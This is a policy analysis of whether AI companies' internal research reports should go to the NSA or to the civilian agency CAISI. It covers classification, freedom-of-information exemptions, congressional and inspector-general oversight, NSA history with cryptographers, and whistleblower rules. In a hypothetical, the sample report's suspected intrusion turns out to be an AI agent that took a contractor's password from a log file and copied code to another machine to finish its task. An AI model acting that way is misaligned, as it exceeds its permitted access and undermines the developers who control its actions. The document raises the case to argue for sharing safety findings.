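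Officials and companies also kept the secret for months, and nobody has published the method. This favours sending such reports to a security agency, but less than it first seems to. If VandeHei is right, CAISI, a civilian agency, held at least part of the same secret and didn't leak it either, so the case can't show that a civilian agency would have been less discreet.

The evidence on speed is mixed. The reported pause at Anthropic began by October, and VandeHei writes that the public warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But if the talks began in summer, at least ten weeks passed before the public heard anything. Other organisations could have used those ten weeks to plan their upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests how useful the information was for planning.

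### The cost of an informal pause

The request to pause is the strongest evidence against giving this role to the NSA alone. After the companies gave the government information, the agency asked them to stop the research. No public document sets out what the pause covers, when it ends or what would happen to a company that refused. Without a formal order, affected researchers and competitors have nothing to challenge in court, and Congress has no text to examine.

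Reuters' sources say the NSA now wants to go further and is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The agency has shown the proposals to companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding or which agency would enforce them, though the Commerce Department has historically controlled exports of cryptography. Clearance rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption programs.

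Whether the pause made anyone safer depends largely on how a foreign laboratory would otherwise learn of the same weaknesses. If it could only steal them, stopping the work leaves less to steal. If it could find them with its own models, the pause delays American defenders without slowing the laboratory. Soghoian expects the second outcome, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources says the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The pause would have used up most of that lead if the estimates applied to cryptography, but they describe general ability, and Chinese models could be much further behind in cryptography or level with American ones.

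The pause may also discourage companies from reporting. A company that expects to lose a line of research if it tells the NSA has a reason to describe its findings vaguely, or not to test its models' cryptographic skills at all. Reuters' sources say researchers are frustrated, and some non-American cryptographers fear losing access to their own work if the government classifies it. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results.

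The encryption findings fell within the NSA's own specialty, so the agency could check the attack and recommend a replacement for the affected algorithm. If a company reported that AI led 40% of its research, the NSA would have no proof to verify and no upgrade to recommend. The agency's success with the encryption findings is therefore a good reason to send it findings of that kind, but it only slightly supports sending it the rest of the report.

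## How a report becomes secret and who then loses sight of it

If a company sent the NSA the whole sample report, the document would stay unclassified unless an official decided to classify it, which officials can do only under certain conditions. Legally, a company's own information is ordinary business property, no matter how much harm a leak would do.

### The conditions for classifying information

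The four conditions come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, cited it as the source of the rules.

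1. The official who makes the decision must have written authority to classify.
2. The government must own the information, control it, or have produced it or had somebody produce it.
3. The information must concern one of eight subjects. These include cryptology, intelligence sources, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of certain systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
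4. The official must expect a leak to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

The second condition protects companies most. The order doesn't define "control", but the NSA would hold its own copy of the sample report, and the company would have written the report for the government. The agency's lawyers could argue that officials may classify that copy. They would have a much weaker argument for classifying the company's own records, which exist whether or not anyone reports them. The company could still publish its training method after sending the report, unless it had signed an agreement not to. Executive Order 14409 allows for "nondisclosure requirements" when companies give the government access to models. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether those requirements bind only the officials or the company too.

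Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born classified", even if a private scientist produces it without government funding. Congress has passed no such law for AI. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a court used the nuclear rules to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on hydrogen bombs that drew on public sources. The order lapsed after a newspaper published similar information.

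Executive Order 13526 also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". This would protect a theory of why large models learn at all from classification better than it would protect the method in part (c) of the sample report, which cuts training costs by two-thirds. That method is close to engineering, and an official who considers the American lead in AI a security matter would find it clearly related to national security.

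Officials also may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, they must leave it unclassified, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

### When the analysis is secret and the report is not

Suppose an NSA analyst compares the company's 2.2-fold speed-up with an intercepted message about a foreign laboratory's progress. The analyst's memo is government work about an intelligence source, and if it leaked, the laboratory would know to change how it communicates. An official can classify that comparison even if the company published the 2.2 figure the same week.

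The secrecy then spreads to later documents. Anyone who summarises the classified parts of the memo must copy its markings, even without authority to classify anything. The order limits this by requiring writers to mark which portions of a document are secret. Where practicable, they should also put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex. The company's figure should therefore stay unclassified inside the memo, but that is little help to a reader without access to the network where the memo is stored.

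Officials can also classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals something new that meets the usual conditions for classification. For example, five companies might each publish the share of its research that AI performs. An NSA table combining those shares with each company's known security weaknesses could show a foreign intelligence service which company to steal from.

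Classified information normally stays secret for 10 years, and officials can extend that to 25. By default, an assessment from late 2026 would stay classified until late 2036, long after it could help anyone manage the models it describes. People can ask for an earlier review and then appeal to an interagency panel. According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), that panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline.

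Officials inside the system also think it keeps too much secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, has made overclassification one of its main concerns. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel discussion on how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence.

### Freedom of information requests

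The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can refuse under nine exemptions, and three of them matter most for internal AI research reports.

Exemption 1 covers classified information. *Exemption 1*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the information must "in fact" be properly classified, so a requester can ask a judge to check. Judges usually defer to the agency on what would damage national security.

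**Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. One unusually broad example is Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, which protects "the organization or any function" of the NSA, even when the information isn't classified.

In January 2010, hackers attacked Google, mainly to get into the email accounts of human rights activists. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for its communications with Google, and the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, a reply known as a Glomar response. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in an opinion by Brown (2012). The court reasoned that any answer might show whether the NSA considered the attack, or the security settings in a commercial product, a threat to government systems, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012). A journalist who asked the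 NSA whether an AI company had reported the intrusion in part (d) could expect the same reply.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency gets from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that business information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Both the NSA and CAISI can use this exemption.

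A civilian recipient could therefore withhold much of the sample report too.

| Part of the report | The NSA | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Capability scores | Could withhold the scores and its own test results, and refuse to confirm that it has the report | Could withhold scores the company keeps private, but would probably have to confirm that it has the report |
| (b) Automation and speed-up | Could classify any comparison with foreign laboratories | Could withhold the annex and unpublished figures, but not figures the company has published |
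| (c) Training method | Could withhold all of it | Could withhold all of it |
| (d) Suspected intrusion | Could withhold all of it and classify any match with foreign hackers | Could withhold the company's security weaknesses and probably anything that would interfere with the FBI's investigation |

Federal law would also let CAISI keep its own commercially valuable findings private for up to five years if it tested the model under a formal cooperative research agreement. State agencies have similar powers. California's AI safety law, for example, exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records act.

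The two kinds of secrecy differ mainly in who can end them. A company can release its trade secrets whenever it likes, or allow CAISI to do so. Only the government can declassify an NSA memo, even if the company agrees to its release. But Exemption 4 has no time limit, so a company that never gives permission could keep a report at CAISI secret for longer than the classification rules would normally allow at the NSA.

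The law would let a civilian agency publish a great deal, but it rarely requires the agency to publish before somebody asks. CAISI stopped publishing evaluations, a pause meant to last while officials put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, Representative Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) cited reports that CAISI had also removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

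Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, goes further and writes that the order leaves no way to obtain the government's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This is slightly overstated, since the order contains no exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. People can still file requests, and requests to the Treasury or Commerce departments may be more successful than those to the NSA. But the benchmark is classified, so requesters are unlikely to get the information they most want.

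### Who would no longer see the findings

Independent scientists would lose the chance to find mistakes. The company in the sample report claims that AI led 40% of its research. An outside researcher might notice that the company had counted hundreds of trivial bug fixes as projects, but only if its counting method were public. The same problem affects the government's own tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could assess the standards. Their staff could catch errors without making anything public, though university scientists without clearances would still have no access.

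Other AI companies might miss a safety finding that they could use. Suppose the company learns that one of its AI agents did the copying in part (d). The agent had found the contractor's password in a log file and moved the code to a faster machine to finish a task. Any developer that gives similar agents access to its servers would want to know this. If the NSA had heard of a similar incident elsewhere and classified its comparison of the two, a third company might not learn of either. The first company could warn the others itself, but that would embarrass it and help its competitors. The NSA could also publish a general warning, as it did in its October guidance on AI agents. That would protect people well enough if it came quickly and explained how the agent got the password.

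Small companies would be at a particular disadvantage. Hickok notes that they can't find out what the government's threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. When officials were about to brief the largest developers in August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that companies not included in the briefing might have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they hadn't seen.

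State officials would lose less, because state law would still require the company to report its own facts to them. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, could receive the company's account of the intrusion, but it would not receive the NSA's judgment that a foreign government was responsible unless someone in the office had a clearance and a reason to see it. Without that judgment, the office might mistake an espionage campaign for an isolated incident at one company.

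Investors could be worse off than state officials. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from putting classified information in their filings. If the NSA told the company in a classified briefing that a foreign laboratory already had the training method, shareholders could keep valuing that method as if it were still secret. The company would still have to disclose serious risks it had discovered on its own.

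The public's largest loss would be information about how fast the research is going. Voters can't judge whether officials are responding sensibly to a 2.2-fold speed-up if they don't know about it. They don't need to know the training method or the contractor's name to make that judgment.

### The case for keeping reports confidential

The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. If CAISI released part (c), every laboratory that lacked the idea could use it within weeks, and the company would have less reason to fund the next discovery.

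Companies may also report more candidly in private, as Anthropic did in its August risk report. This single example is modest evidence, but one would expect managers to write less candidly when they know journalists and competitors will read the report.

Neither argument requires classification. A civilian agency can promise confidentiality under Exemption 4 and keep part (c) in a locked system. Classification adds vetted readers, protection for intelligence sources and criminal penalties for some leaks. These protections are worth having for a foreign comparison or a usable attack on encryption, but they add much less for the headline figures in part (b).

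Secrecy also limits who can help. A company can hire an outside expert to assess its safety finding, but once the useful evidence is in a classified NSA analysis, the expert needs a clearance and the agency's permission to see it.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA has tried before to control research it didn't own. In the 1970s, it had a near monopoly on advanced American cryptography. Then university researchers began working on the subject because businesses were connecting their computers and needed to protect the data.

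In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind modern public-key encryption. They had used no secret material, but the NSA "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", according to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Under the ownership test in today's order, the technique would not have counted as classified.

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society hosting an upcoming talk by Hellman's group to warn that the talk might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought the researchers could go ahead, but told Hellman that if a court convicted them, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman gave the talk on behalf of two students, who stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone (Wallerstein 1982,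 *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

The agency also tried to influence research funding. In 1975, it told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university science, that only the NSA could fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this, but the foundation agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals. NSA reviewers then approved a proposal from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help invent RSA, which soon became one of the most widely used forms of encryption. According to the NSA history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". If experts in cryptography could miss this, an NSA officer reading a short account of an AI training method could easily miss its importance too.

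Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, first wanted a law to restrict the publication of cryptography research, but the bill had no chance in Congress. Existing law didn't help much either. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a 1978 Justice Department memorandum concluding that the government could not constitutionally use the arms export rules to block private scientists' cryptographic ideas before publication.

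Inman then asked for a compromise. In 1980, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The members, none of whom had sought a clearance, considered making every author submit papers to the NSA. They rejected the idea, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed.

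In 1981, the group recommended a voluntary trial.

1. An author would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays that it wanted, and would explain them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to five reviewers. The NSA director would choose two and the president's science adviser three.
4. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

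George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary system might be the first step to a compulsory one.

By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two raised security problems, which its staff resolved with the authors. The agency was still unhappy, because a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal's reviewers before the NSA had finished reading it.

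Accounts of what happened next conflict. Pierce wrote in 1984 that the system had failed and researchers had almost entirely ignored it. Wallerstein's figures suggest this was too harsh, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 1996, the National Research Council reported that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people used it for a decade before it "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many uses. The procedure probably remained officially in effect while fewer and fewer authors used it.

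In 1989, Xerox held back a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the 1977 talk, and said the NSA had asked it to. The agency had no record of reviewing the paper. A programmer named John Gilmore got a copy and distributed it anyway, according to the news story *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*.

Foreign governments adopted strong encryption more slowly than Inman had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had forecast. Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that, given the choice again, he would have prioritized getting good encryption to American companies quickly. In December 2026, the NSA was urging companies to adopt it quickly.

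The episode shows that scientists will cooperate with a security agency when it makes few requests and lets them refuse. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would work elsewhere. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the NSA understood the work and used it every day. AI has many thousands of researchers, and the NSA has no comparable expertise in most of their work. A reporting system for five or six companies would be easier to manage than one for the whole field, but each company's report would summarise hundreds of projects.

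Hellman wanted to publish, and newspapers supported him, whereas an AI company that has just made its training three times cheaper usually wants to keep the method secret. If the NSA classified its analysis of the method, the company might be relieved, and nobody outside would know there was a decision to challenge.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The government does have one way to silence a private inventor whose work it doesn't own. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention if disclosure might harm national security. Davida received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device, and faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he violated it. Three engineers in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler. Inman had decided in that case to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA history quoted in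 Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within months.

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the NSA sponsored only two. A video on patent law, *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, including 18 new orders on private inventors.

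A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can renew it annually without limit (Federal Register, 2025). Nestor (2026) writes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that most orders fall on government employees and contractors. Private inventors may have no warning that anyone will consider their work dangerous, though in theory they can seek compensation. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls the orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they stop citizens from speaking about their own ideas. It also notes that the government hasn't released the criteria it uses.

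The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications. A company that keeps the method in part (c) as a trade secret never files an application, and sending a report to the NSA doesn't count as filing. But an NSA official who had read part (c) would recognise the method if the company later tried to patent it, and could ask for an order. A company that hopes to patent its research might therefore prefer to apply first and report afterwards.

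## Who oversees an intelligence or defense recipient

Once officials classify an analysis of the sample report, only people with clearances can check whether the analysis is sound and whether the agency is using the report lawfully. Congress set up much of the system for these checks in the 1970s, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. By late 2026, several parts of that system were in poor condition.

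### The bodies that can look inside

In Congress, the House and Senate intelligence committees see the most of what these agencies do. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can subpoena documents and witnesses. They also shape the NSA's budget through a classified schedule that has the force of law, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains. Congress could therefore cut off funding without announcing it if it disliked how the NSA was using companies' reports.

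The duty to inform may not cover AI companies' research reports to the NSA, because the agency's lawyers could argue that receiving them is cybersecurity work rather than an intelligence activity. A reporting law could prevent this argument by naming the committees that must see the reports.

The armed services committees have similar powers over the Defense Department. They would expect to hear if the military planned a purchase around part (a), while the intelligence committees would expect to hear if analysts compared part (c) with intercepts. Each might see only part of what the government did with the report. The Senate Intelligence Committee already complains that barriers between secret military and intelligence programmes make it harder to oversee space activities.

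In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill forbidding intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the congressional intelligence committees, which suggests that the committees haven't always received what they were entitled to. The Senate version would require reports to Congress on novel uses of AI before intelligence agencies deploy them. But none of its AI sections would require the NSA to tell Congress what it learns about companies' research.

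After the Democrats' midterm victories, Representative Jim Himes is in line to chair the House committee. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) calls Himes the intelligence agencies' strongest ally in Congress, so the committee may not question the agencies any harder under Democratic control.

**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside the agencies. The NSA and the Defense Department each have one, and another covers the whole intelligence community. They can read classified files, interview staff and subpoena documents from companies, but they can only recommend changes. The Defense Secretary can halt some investigations by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but then has to tell Congress.

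In January 2025, President Trump fired the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge ruled that September that the firings were illegal but didn't reinstate anyone. An inspector general who caught NSA engineers copying part (c) would therefore have good reason to fear being fired. The House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers, which would help in fraud cases but wouldn't protect the inspector general from being fired.

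**The Government Accountability Office (GAO).** The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress. It can sue most agencies for their records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. For those records, it depends on cooperation or pressure from a committee. In its report, the Senate committee orders a GAO audit of how intelligence agencies help vet Chinese students and researchers who apply for visas. Congress could order a similar audit of how the NSA stores and uses companies' reports. The GAO's last permanent head finished a fifteen-year term in December 2025, and an acting head took over.

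The five members of the **Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** can read classified files and publish what they find, but they can't order an agency to do anything. The board's then chairman told Congress that its job is to balance counterterrorism with privacy and civil liberties (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). A report on automated AI research has little to do with terrorism, so Congress would probably have to widen the board's remit before it could oversee an agency that receives one.

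The board also lacks the three members it needs to conduct oversight business. In early 2025, Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. A judge overturned the firings that May, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In July, the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The case was still before the appeals court in November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members.

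Williams has explained that an October 2024 policy lets staff continue projects that the full board had opened, and publish the results, while one member remains. In April 2026, the staff published a report that largely praised Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American technology companies. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union as saying the report "should not be taken seriously". In its present state, the board could probably not open an investigation into AI research reports even if Congress widened its remit.

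The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance requests, meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. It would see the sample report only if officials cited it in a request, for example to monitor the contractor in part (d).

In March 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702. A senator says that the court "found major compliance problems". *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in November to get the ruling, which it argues the government had to publish by 13 September. Congress had let Section 702 expire in June, so EPIC calls the court's order the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. If the senator is right, the secret court did its job, but the public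 can't read about the problems while Congress debates whether to revive the law.

### The same checks on a civilian agency

| Check | NSA as recipient | CAISI as recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Intelligence and armed services committees, often in closed session | Science and commerce committees, mostly in public |
| Inspector general | Can read everything, but often reports in secret | Commerce Department's inspector general, who publishes most reports |
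| GAO | Can audit, but can't sue for foreign intelligence records | Can audit and sue for records |
| Privacy board | Can review counterterrorism work only | No practical role |
| Public rulemaking | The law exempts military functions | Compulsory for most binding rules |
| Lawsuits | Secrecy can deprive a plaintiff of evidence | Companies can challenge a rule, and journalists can sue for records |

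In public rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and has to answer the important ones. A court can strike down the final rule if the agency ignored a serious problem. If Congress told the Commerce Department to define when AI "led" a project, outside researchers could point out loopholes in the draft, and officials would have to respond. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA's classified criteria for covered frontier models won't go through this process.

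Civilian agencies' advantage is smaller in practice than in the table. CAISI works mainly through voluntary agreements, which don't require rulemaking. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it used export control powers that Congress has exempted from most ordinary court review. A reporting law would need to explicitly require public rules and court review, whichever civilian office received the reports.

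### Criticism of Executive Order 14409

Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. When the government evaluates drugs, cars or construction projects, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can examine. The order also doesn't mention privacy or civil liberties, although the NSA will get early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people.

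The Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) focuses more on who is in charge. The order doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if the company disputes their findings. CISA, which helps run the process, has lost a third of its staff. The center describes Congress, which alone could create and fund an independent testing authority, as "missing in action".

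Mingyan Liu, who proposed the outside assessors discussed earlier, also wants published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The Federation of American Scientists paper proposes that NIST write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Cleared officials would still make the final decisions about models. Liu accepts that outside assessment would take extra time and money.

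These criticisms are mostly right about the order, but an executive order can't remove the NSA's duties to Congress. The intelligence committees can still demand the benchmark, the scores and the reasons for a decision. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, argues that his committee has "a heightened responsibility to conduct rigorous oversight" because the agencies work out of public view. Cleared legislators could also read the training method in part (c), which a responsible civilian agency would never publish.

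Defenders of a secret recipient can also point to the weaknesses of the present alternative, voluntary disclosure by companies. Anthropic, for example, refused to give a House of Commons committee the evidence it had cut from METR's assessment. If the NSA had held that evidence, a congressional committee could have subpoenaed it.

The trouble is that legislators who find something wrong may be unable to tell anyone.

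### The telephone records programme

Starting in late 2001, the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. At first the agency relied on the president's authority, and officials told only a few leaders in Congress about the program.

In May 2006, the surveillance court began ordering phone companies to hand over the records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to an investigation. It renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the oversight board's summary in barnoldlaw's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). But the court did not issue an opinion explaining why this was legal until August 2013, as Kenny (2014) notes, citing the same report.

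The intelligence committees knew about the programme. Before Congress renewed the law in 2011, officials prepared a classified summary for all members to read in a secure room. The House Intelligence Committee didn't forward the invitation to other members, and as a result many representatives voted without the chance to read it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who knew the details, could only warn that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law.

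In March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't correct it in public.

The secret court did catch violations. In 2009, the government admitted to Judge Reggie Walton that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of them met the court's standard of suspicion. Walton restricted the searches for months, and wrote that staff had broken the privacy rules so often that an essential part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The court later lifted the restrictions. (Walton was also the judge who overturned the privacy board firings in 2025.)

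In June 2013, Snowden leaked an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Phone customers could then show that the government had their records, which gave them grounds to sue. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone had monitored them. In December, one federal judge found the telephone programme probably unconstitutional, but another upheld it.

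Thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for an unclassified report, according to Free Government Information. In January 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's phone records programme "lacks a viable legal foundation" and recommended ending it, though two of its five members opposed that recommendation (IAPP, *PCLOB NSA Phone Program Is Illegal*). The board examined a dozen cases in which the records had linked contacts to a terrorism suspect, and found that most of the benefit was in confirming what the FBI had learned independently (The Christian Science Monitor, *NSA data sweeps are illegal and should be stopped, report says*). A review group appointed by President Obama made similar recommendations (EFF, 2014).

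In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. Congress ended bulk collection the next month and required the government to release important surveillance court rulings.

All three branches of government had approved the programme in secret, and the leak exposed it to people willing to question it. Judges and legislators with clearances had been reasonably good at catching breaches of the programme's rules, but much worse at asking whether it should exist. They would probably notice if an NSA employee opened part (c) without permission, but they might be slower to question a secret legal opinion that allowed the NSA to train its own models with the method.

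AI companies have an advantage over phone customers, who did not know that the NSA held their records. A company knows what it has reported, and it has lawyers and lobbyists. But it would have to find out about the secondary use before it could object.

The government could have published its interpretation of Section 215 without naming any suspects. Likewise, a reporting law could require the NSA to publish its rules for using companies' reports while keeping the reports secret.

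### AI inside a secret agency

Oversight becomes even harder when an agency uses AI to reach its conclusions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the "double black box". The outer box is the usual secrecy of national security work (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025). The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its programmers generally can't follow.

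Suppose the NSA uses a model to compare part (c) with millions of intercepted messages. The model flags a match, and the agency tells the White House that a foreign laboratory already has the method. When an inspector general later asks why the model flagged those messages, the analyst can't fully explain, and the outside researchers best able to test the model don't have clearances. If the match was wrong, the company may have stopped protecting a method that its competitor didn't have.

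In an essay on the argument, Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks proposes several remedies.

- Congress could pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the rules for covert action, under which the president approves operations in writing and informs the intelligence committees. If it couldn't agree on that, it could at least require regular reports on how agencies use AI.
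- A joint committee on AI, with permanent staff, could give both chambers the technical expertise they lack.
- Government lawyers could review a system before an agency adopts it, and several agencies could jointly examine the riskiest ones.
- Foreign allies, states and technology companies could use their leverage, since agencies need their cooperation and information.

The privacy lawyer Faiza Patel supports more reporting to Congress but doubts that the covert action model suits AI. That model assumes separate, identifiable operations, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce countless results (Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*). Patel also doubts that companies will restrain agencies, because they eagerly promote AI for national security. She would rather strengthen internal watchdogs with minimum staffing levels and direct channels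 to the congressional committees.

Patel's first objection matters less for company reports, because an agency could log when each report arrived, who opened it and each new purpose it was used for. Congress could ask to be told of each new purpose without following everything the agency's AI did. The joint committee is the most promising of Deeks's ideas here, since its staff could track a report through both military and intelligence work. Deeks's book also suggests an expert board like the privacy board, though after the firings of 2025 such a board would need better protection from the president.

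### Employees who want to report wrongdoing

An employee may know about a problem before any overseer does. For example, an engineer at the fictional company might read the access logs and conclude that an AI agent copied the training code in part (d), but managers might still tell the government that the contractor did it. The engineer's options would depend on three sets of rules.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Intelligence whistleblower law |
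| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the act | Legal violations, serious dangers, and security failures that could let someone steal AI technology | Serious abuses or legal violations in intelligence work |
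| Whom they can tell | Certain colleagues, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Their employer, federal officials or Congress | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees |
| After retaliation | Can sue | Can complain to the Labor Department, then sue | Mostly limited to reviews inside the executive branch |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act may not cover this engineer, because copied training code doesn't necessarily create a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected crimes to the government. The federal bill, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fit the case better, because it specifically covers security failures that expose AI to theft.

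Suppose the NSA briefs the engineer on a classified finding that a foreign service controls the outside address. The company's logs stay unclassified, so the engineer can still show them to the state attorney general. But revealing the NSA's finding to state officials without clearances could be a crime, and the engineer would struggle to explain why the company's account misled the NSA without revealing what the NSA had concluded.

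The engineer could take the classified part to an intelligence inspector general. Under the usual procedure, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. This procedure covers the engineer only if the company counts as a contractor to an intelligence agency, and a company that just sends the NSA a report might not.

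The procedure can also fail. In 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general found that a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees for weeks because the Justice Department had concluded that it didn't meet the law's definition of an "urgent concern".

Whistleblowers need instructions on how to contact the committees securely, and the Senate's intelligence bill would make one modest improvement by requiring inspectors general to provide them within seven days. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, presents this as protecting the right to bring complaints to Congress promptly. The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected another whistleblower amendment from Wyden by nine votes to eight, with every Republican opposed.

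An employee who objected to what the government did with a report would have even less protection. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If NSA engineers used the company's training method to build a hacking model, an employee who reported the danger would need to know whether that use was lawful, and the legal opinion might be classified. A reporting law could let any employee of a reporting company go to the intelligence community's inspector general, with the same protection from retaliation that a contractor has.

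## When the recipient also uses the technology

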